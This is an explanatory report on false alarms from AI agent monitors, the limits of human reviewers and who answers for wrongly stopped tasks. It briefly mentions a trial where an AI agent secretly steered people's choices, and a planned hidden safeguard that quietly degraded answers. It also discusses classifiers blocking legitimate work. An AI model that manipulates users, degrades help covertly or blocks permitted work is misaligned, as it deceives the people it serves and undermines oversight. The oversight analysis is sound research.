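The share of false alarms varied greatly between benchmarks, even for the same monitor. For AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, 45% of alarms were false on one benchmark and 9% on another, Agent-SafetyBench. Two monitors raised 4,054 alarms on Agent-SafetyBench, of which 638 were false. The method placed 94 of these false alarms in the top 5% of the list, compared with 66 for the best single earlier method. More than half of the alarms it placed in the top 5% were therefore genuine.

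Harmful trajectories are rarer in deployment than in either benchmark, so a larger share of alarms would probably be false, by a wide margin. If half of a benchmark's trajectories are harmful and 45% of its alarms are false, a classifier with the same error rates would produce 99.9% false alarms in a deployment where one trajectory in 1,000 is harmful.

At that point, a developer who wants examples of false alarms can pick alarms at random. Reversing the ranking would be more useful, because the rare genuine alarm is most likely to be among those that look least like false alarms.

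## How well human reviewers correct a classifier's errors

Ranking alarms for review helps only if reviewers judge them correctly. People check AI systems in three roles. Approvers decide on each action before it runs, as developers do in Claude Code's manual mode. Flag reviewers read what a classifier has flagged and decide whether the flag was right. Appeal reviewers see only the flags that users contest.

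An approver could catch harm that a classifier would miss, but nearly everything she sees is harmless. A flag reviewer can overturn false alarms but never sees the harm that the classifier failed to flag. Appeals help only users who know about the flag and contest it. If a classifier blocks 1,000 harmless requests, users appeal 100 of the blocks and the company lifts 80, the company can truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed, although it has corrected only 8% of the false alarms.

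Most flags may never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000.

### Why reviewers stop noticing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgement without checking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people in a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more recent trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly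 promoting. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the agent could have changed far fewer choices than that.

A reviewer with automation bias will uphold false alarms, but fatigue can have the opposite effect. Too many alarms make reviewers less attentive, which is called alert fatigue, and too many permission prompts cause a similar loss of attention called approval fatigue. An approver who clicks "yes" out of habit never blocks a harmless action, but she also lets harmful ones through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to oversee the work.

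*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code is in that script, which even a well-rested reviewer couldn't judge from the prompt alone.

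The retailer Target had a costly failure of this kind in 2013. Its new detection software spotted the malware intruders had installed, according to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that security teams often avoid automatic responses because false alarms are so common.

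Attention also suffers when true alarms are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested how well people find targets in images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was much more common.

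In later experiments with simulated luggage X-rays, people also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. They could still tell dangerous bags from safe ones about as well as when targets were common, but they were less willing to call a bag dangerous. A flag reviewer who responded the same way would dismiss more false alarms, but also more genuine flags. At a classifier precision of 2%, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

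People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt at seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was giving them short periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. All this research concerns images, so the effect on someone reading an agent's commands could be larger or smaller.

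### Anthropic's test of manual approval

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of people who review permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

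The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also give the overlap between them:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

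Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign of habit. The figure alone is weak evidence, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9%. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read them, though they may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than unsafe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so many users had no careful review for auto mode to replace.

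In a separate analysis, Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. But the two groups may have involved different kinds of work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, the manual sessions include more work where a mistake would be serious.

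The experiment with testers avoids that problem because both reviewers judged the same commands, but it has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers were not risking their own code. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these factors probably don't explain all of it, but developers protecting their own work might well do better than 13.6%.

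The study also measures only missed dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, or how many auto mode blocked in the same sessions. The testers didn't see a classifier's verdict, so the result doesn't show how well people overturn false alarms.

### How often people overturn false alarms

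Security analysts sort false alarms from real ones every day. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million alerts from one security operations centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. They found that most "false positives" were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The "99%" in their study's title is one analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms, not a measurement.

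Analysts need local knowledge to recognise a benign trigger. At one centre, they investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking team sat next to them, but nobody had mentioned the tool. In the survey, 15 of the 20 practitioners agreed that keeping up with such changes was difficult but necessary. Analysts who work for outside customers may never see the records they need. They also have a reason to pass on doubtful alarms, because missing a real attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine.

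Alahmadi and colleagues didn't measure how often analysts reached the right verdict. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) found that operators were often right about true threats but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. That makes it hard for others to check a decision to dismiss an alarm.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports averages from which we can roughly estimate the share of false alarms that participants dismissed, though it doesn't give the share itself. The 51 participants, recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, played junior analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about accounts that had apparently logged in from two cities too far apart for someone to have travelled between them in the time between logins.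 A guide explained how to recognise harmless causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. One group saw 25 false alarms and the other saw 43.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 78% | 69% |
| False alarms dismissed | about 72% | about 77% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 42% |
| Time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

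These reviewers corrected roughly three quarters of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed between a fifth and a third of the true ones. The second group's precision was lower mainly because it had far more false alarms to judge and few true ones. The paper attributes the drop partly to that group's tendency to escalate doubtful alarms, but the group dismissed at least as large a share of the false alarms as the other did. The difference in true alarms escalated wasn't statistically significant, though with only seven true alarms per person the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The experiment was also a weak test of fatigue because it lasted less than an hour.

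*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the review of AI agents. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. For 44 participants, a model had decided in advance which actions needed human approval. It escalated all seven actions that went beyond the tasks and raised false alarms on three of the necessary ones.

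These participants approved about 89% of the necessary actions that the model escalated, a figure calculated from the overall completion rate. They also approved 46% of the oversteps. People who were asked about all 18 actions approved 40% of the oversteps, so fewer prompts didn't make reviewers stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire people.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. A call to the airport to confirm a flight counts as an overstep in the experiment because the task didn't include it, but 84% of participants approved it. A real user might well have approved it too, which would make the flag a false alarm. By contrast, only 30% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Participants were also playing scripted roles, with no money or privacy at stake.

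Both experiments suggest that people can clear most false alarms when the prompt contains enough information, but that they also clear many correct alarms. Neither tested appeals, where the reviewer hears the user's explanation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in the research, most of which consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

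### When a reviewer improves on the classifier

Suppose a person reviewed the flags in the earlier example of a million actions, where auto mode raised about 4,000 false alarms and caught 83 of 100 harmful actions. If she approved actions at the rates found in Yan's experiment, she would clear about 3,560 of the false alarms but also release about 38 of the 83 harmful actions. Precision would rise from 2% to about 9%, but the miss rate would rise from 17% to 55%. Her review would be worthwhile only if allowing a harmful action were less than about 94 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

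A second reviewer adds most when her errors differ from the first reviewer's, but Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They blocked six of the 116 it allowed, when they would have blocked about 16 if their decisions had been independent of auto mode's. The commands auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to judge too. A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or auto mode blocked it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than auto mode alone.

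Reviewers are more likely to make different errors from the classifier if they have different information. A developer may know that her company has moved its code to a new server, or that nobody needs the old branches any more, but she can't apply that knowledge if the prompt doesn't tell her which server or branches are involved. Reviewing actions one at a time can also mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a permitted step can complete something the user has forbidden, and that a reviewer with the full log will see this only if they are willing to piece the steps together. Reviewers also need to connect the steps to recognise a false alarm when an earlier step explains why an alarming command is safe.

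At 21.4 seconds each, the 4,083 flags in the example would take about 24 hours to review. Piecing together an agent's log would probably take longer per flag, because a log can run to hundreds of steps, while the alarms in that experiment had only six fields. It makes more sense to give people fewer flags and more time for each, as the Gusto engineer does when he reserves his own checking for live systems.

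A company can test its reviewers by adding cases whose answers it already knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how often staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. If the reviewers check a classifier's flags, the test cases should also include harmless actions. Test cases may help keep reviewers alert, too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that trials with known targets and feedback reduced misses, but its results suggest that the benefit may not extend to other kinds of target. For example, a reviewer who practised only on stolen passwords might still miss a deleted database.

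### A reviewer who sees only the summary

One analyst whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had a customer that sold a fold-down table called a "drop table". `DROP TABLE` is also the command that deletes a table of records from a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't simply turn the rule off. An agent that records a furniture shop's orders in a database could trigger the same kind of false alarm.

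In one week, the shop's classifier flags 100 actions that contain the phrase. Ninety-five record a sale, and five would delete a table that the shop needs. The classifier writes the same summary for all 100: "The agent tried to drop a table in the live database without permission."

A reviewer who reads only these summaries can't separate the sales from the deletions better than chance, however experienced or attentive she is. She will probably uphold all 100 flags, since each summary describes something dangerous, and all 95 false alarms would then stand. If she released every action instead, the shop would lose five tables.

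Because a person has confirmed all 100 of the classifier's flags, the company may then conclude that it is excellent, even though its true precision is 5%. If the developer retrains it on those verdicts, the next version will make the same mistake.

A reviewer who sees the commands themselves can clear the sales in seconds, because each one adds a row containing the product's name. She needs more information to judge the deletions, since the same command could be part of a clean-up the user requested. She could probably judge them from the user's request and the table's name, without the rest of the log.

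Asking the reviewer for a verdict before showing her the classifier's might also help, but it may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgements with the help of an AI that is usually right, and concludes that giving such people useful assistance is far from simple.

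## Who is responsible when a harmless action is flagged

A person can be responsible for a false alarm in the sense that they caused it, that they could correct it, or that they owe the affected person an explanation or a remedy. These often apply to different people. For example, a reviewer who upholds a false alarm because of a misleading summary lets the error stand but didn't create it.

### One stopped task

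Suppose a small software company sells an accounting agent that runs on an OpenAI model. A client asks the agent to copy her old invoices to a new system and delete the originals. Halfway through the deletions, OpenAI's monitor stops the conversation, because an agent that deletes financial records in bulk may have misunderstood its instructions. The client wanted every deletion, so the flag is a false positive. An employee of the software company has to deal with the alert.

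| | Caused the error | Can correct it | Owes an explanation or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by how it built and tuned the monitor | Can improve the monitor, but offers no general way to resume the conversation | Yes, to the software company |
| Software company | Partly, if its instructions to the agent left out the client's permission | Can finish the job by hand or in a new conversation | Yes, to the client |
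| Employee | No | Only if she can see the client's request and has permission to restart the job | To her employer, for how carefully she checked |
| Client | No, if her request was clear | Can confirm what she wanted | No |

The software company may owe the client a remedy even if it did nothing wrong, because she pays the company for the work and has no contract with OpenAI.

The number of false alarms can also depend on who loses time to them. Suppose a harmful action takes 1,000 minutes to repair and a needless stop wastes 60. A developer that counts all of this time should stop the agent when the probability of harm exceeds about 5.7%. If it counts only six of the 60 minutes, because its customers lose the rest, it will stop the agent at 0.6%. Ignoring part of the harm from actions the monitor misses would raise the threshold.

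### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in Elish's cases absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions in isolation from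 the design and management that led to them.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the autopilot and pilot fail together, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned.

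Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly right after a widely reported accident. False alarms rarely make the news, so her idea applies to them only in part. The person closest to the error is more likely to lose time or a customer than to face public blame.

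Her argument also doesn't excuse a reviewer who could have got the decision right. If the employee in the invoice case has half an hour, the full log, the client's written request and the authority to restart the job, she is responsible for her decision. If she closes the alert unread and leaves the invoices split between two systems, she causes the rest of the delay, even though OpenAI caused the initial stop.

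Elish's comparisons support this distinction. The Therac-25 technicians could tell something was wrong only when patients reported pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The Air France pilots had enough information, but years of automation had left them badly prepared to use it. A reviewer therefore needs practice as well as time, information and authority. If her employer gives her 400 flags in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and the employer is responsible for many of the mistakes that follow.

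### OpenAI's terms for a stopped conversation

OpenAI tells companies that a flag from its misalignment monitoring means only that someone should review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent departed from its instructions, and the monitor may flag legitimate activity. After a stop, the company should not send further actions or retry automatically. It should have the responsible user or operator compare the agent's work with what they intended, and check any changes already made.

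Leaving this check to the software company makes sense because OpenAI can't know whether the accounting client wanted her invoices deleted, but the company can ask her. The company also needs to know why the monitor flagged the action. The automatic alert contains only an identification number, which the company uses to retrieve the details. The reason given there is either blank or a description of the category of concern, without a transcript or full report. If it is blank, an employee with a 600-step log has to check every step without knowing what problem to look for.

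Some customers have an arrangement under which OpenAI retains none of their data, and as a result they may not be told why a task was stopped. OpenAI says the same can happen to people who use its phone apps, even if they haven't chosen such an arrangement. In both cases, the user can't resume the chat. OpenAI advises users who can resume to leave the task stopped if they can't determine whether continuing is appropriate. This is sensible when harm is possible, but an unclear explanation can then leave a false alarm uncorrected. OpenAI's instructions describe no procedure for contesting the flag.

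The technical choices of the company deploying the agent also affect what a false alarm does. OpenAI can stop a conversation if the company's software uses features that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Without those features, the company can receive alerts, but the agent carries on. An older interface, Chat Completions, has no misalignment monitoring, so a company that switched to it to avoid false alarms would also lose the protection.

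Elish's point about autopilot certification also applies here. If the monitor is officially meant only to identify actions that need review, flagging harmless work does not count as a malfunction. Any false alarm that is not caught in review then looks like the operator's mistake, even if OpenAI gave her no explanation of the flag to examine.

*Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily suspend access after suspicious activity. If a customer attaches a separate identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can suspend one user, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. A false alarm about one user could cut off 400 people at a company that never added them. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day suspension ends has to contact support.

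### Verified access

A classifier can't tell an honest request from a malicious one if the words are identical, so OpenAI and Anthropic ask some users for evidence about themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the company's programme, which began that February, as a way to reduce the friction this ambiguity causes for defenders.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, with stricter requirements for more dangerous work. An individual who wants to analyse malware needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Authorised penetration testing requires the next level, which is open only to organisations and involves background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers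 and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The highest level covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

Some applicants are approved easily. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a security request that was blocked and an approval that came a few days after applying. Applicants may also be rejected for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In October, Anthropic said it also considered an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Approved users may still trigger false alarms, and by default they have to let Anthropic retain their data.

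Neither company's description of its programme gives a figure for the misuse it prevents, so any comparison with the burden has to use invented numbers. The earlier example had 100 identical requests about login code, ten of them from attackers. Suppose 60 of the honest users and one attacker pass verification, and the classifier blocks everyone else. Compared with blocking all 100, verification cuts the false alarms from 90 to 30 but lets one attacker through. Compared with blocking nobody, it stops nine attackers, but 30 honest users can't get help and the other 60 have to apply for it.

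Whether the application saves a user time depends on how often the classifier interrupts her. If it takes an hour and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, she recovers the hour after avoiding six false alarms. A penetration tester who gets four a day would recover it on the second day, but a programmer who gets two a year would need three years and might reasonably never apply. The remaining false alarms will then mostly affect occasional users, as well as new firms and others who can't meet the requirements.

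Asking for identification seems fair when the work could do serious damage and only the applicant can supply the evidence. It is harder to justify for everyday programming. Anthropic says users don't need the programme to review code or patch known problems, but its classifiers have also interrupted routine security work. The right remedy for those errors is a better classifier, since the user has nothing unusual to prove.

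### A restriction users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to restrict help with developing frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them or designing the chips they run on. Users could not have contested this restriction because they would not have known about it. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, its report on the model's testing and safeguards, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

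Anthropic would let Fable 5 answer such requests less effectively, instead of openly handing them to a weaker model as it did with biology requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes the planned methods, which included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's activations or parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

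The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company was worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to ignore the terms would benefit. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reason for keeping its safeguard hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

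*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model properly. Zvi thought Anthropic could legitimately withhold help with frontier research but made a serious mistake by hiding that it was doing so. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that requests through the API would return a reason for the refusal.

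Users can't appeal an error that is hidden from them. Suppose a student asks for help with training a small model across four university computers. The classifier wrongly flags this as frontier development, and Fable 5 gives her a poor plan. She sees only that the plan doesn't work, which could equally be due to a difficult problem, an ordinary mistake by the model or an unclear question. She doesn't know there is a decision to challenge, and she may well blame herself.

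Anthropic would also have had less evidence about its own errors, as OpenAI did when it rerouted requests without notifying users. Anthropic would probably have received no complaints, whether the restriction had affected 300 harmless requests or 3. Its staff could have checked a sample of requests, but they would often have had to guess what the user was working on.

Anthropic's argument about probing has some merit, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it passes. A visible safeguard may therefore need a wider safety margin and flag more harmless requests. But the student who sees a notice knows that a weaker model wrote her plan, and she can ask elsewhere. Several visible errors could easily do less damage than one hidden error that ruins a month of experiments.

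Notifying users of a flag doesn't guarantee them an effective appeal. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* quotes Anthropic's advice to report mistaken flags through a feedback command or a thumbs-down button, or through an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic said these reports help it tune the classifiers, which may prevent later errors but doesn't necessarily fix the one reported. Account sanctions have a clearer appeal route. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a form for contesting a ban and a button for requesting a review of a hold on an organisation. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails about account warnings.

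### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with all of these can fairly take responsibility for her verdicts. Neither article gives the person affected a right of appeal.

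These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, delays them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses of these systems. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows.

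An ordinary coding or accounting assistant would usually fall outside these categories, so neither article would govern its monitor, but an agent that ranks job applicants would fall within them. If an employer used a monitor's flags to evaluate its programmers, the rules on employment might also cover the monitor, and false alarms could count against the programmers.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a host removes content, or suspends an account or service, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, it generally has to tell the user why. The explanation has to include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 20 covers online platforms, which also make users' content available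 to the public, though most small companies are exempt. Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints so that they aren't made by automation alone.

A social network clearly has to follow Articles 17 and 20. It is less certain that storing private conversations makes a chatbot a hosting service, and Article 20 probably doesn't apply to those conversations because the public can't see them. OpenAI says that a misalignment flag doesn't establish a policy violation. If it stops a conversation because the agent may have misunderstood, it isn't penalising the user's content, so Article 17 might not require it to give a reason even if ChatGPT counts as a host.

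Whatever the type of service, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Blocking one question would hardly have a significant enough effect, but suspending a freelance security tester for a week might if she depended on the service for her income. If a human reviewer had genuinely considered her case before the suspension, Article 22 would not apply.

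None of these provisions is likely to help the accounting client. Her assistant is not a high-risk system, its conversations are private, and an interrupted transfer of invoices probably isn't significant enough for Article 22. She would have to rely on her contract with the software company, and the company would have to rely on whatever OpenAI had promised it.
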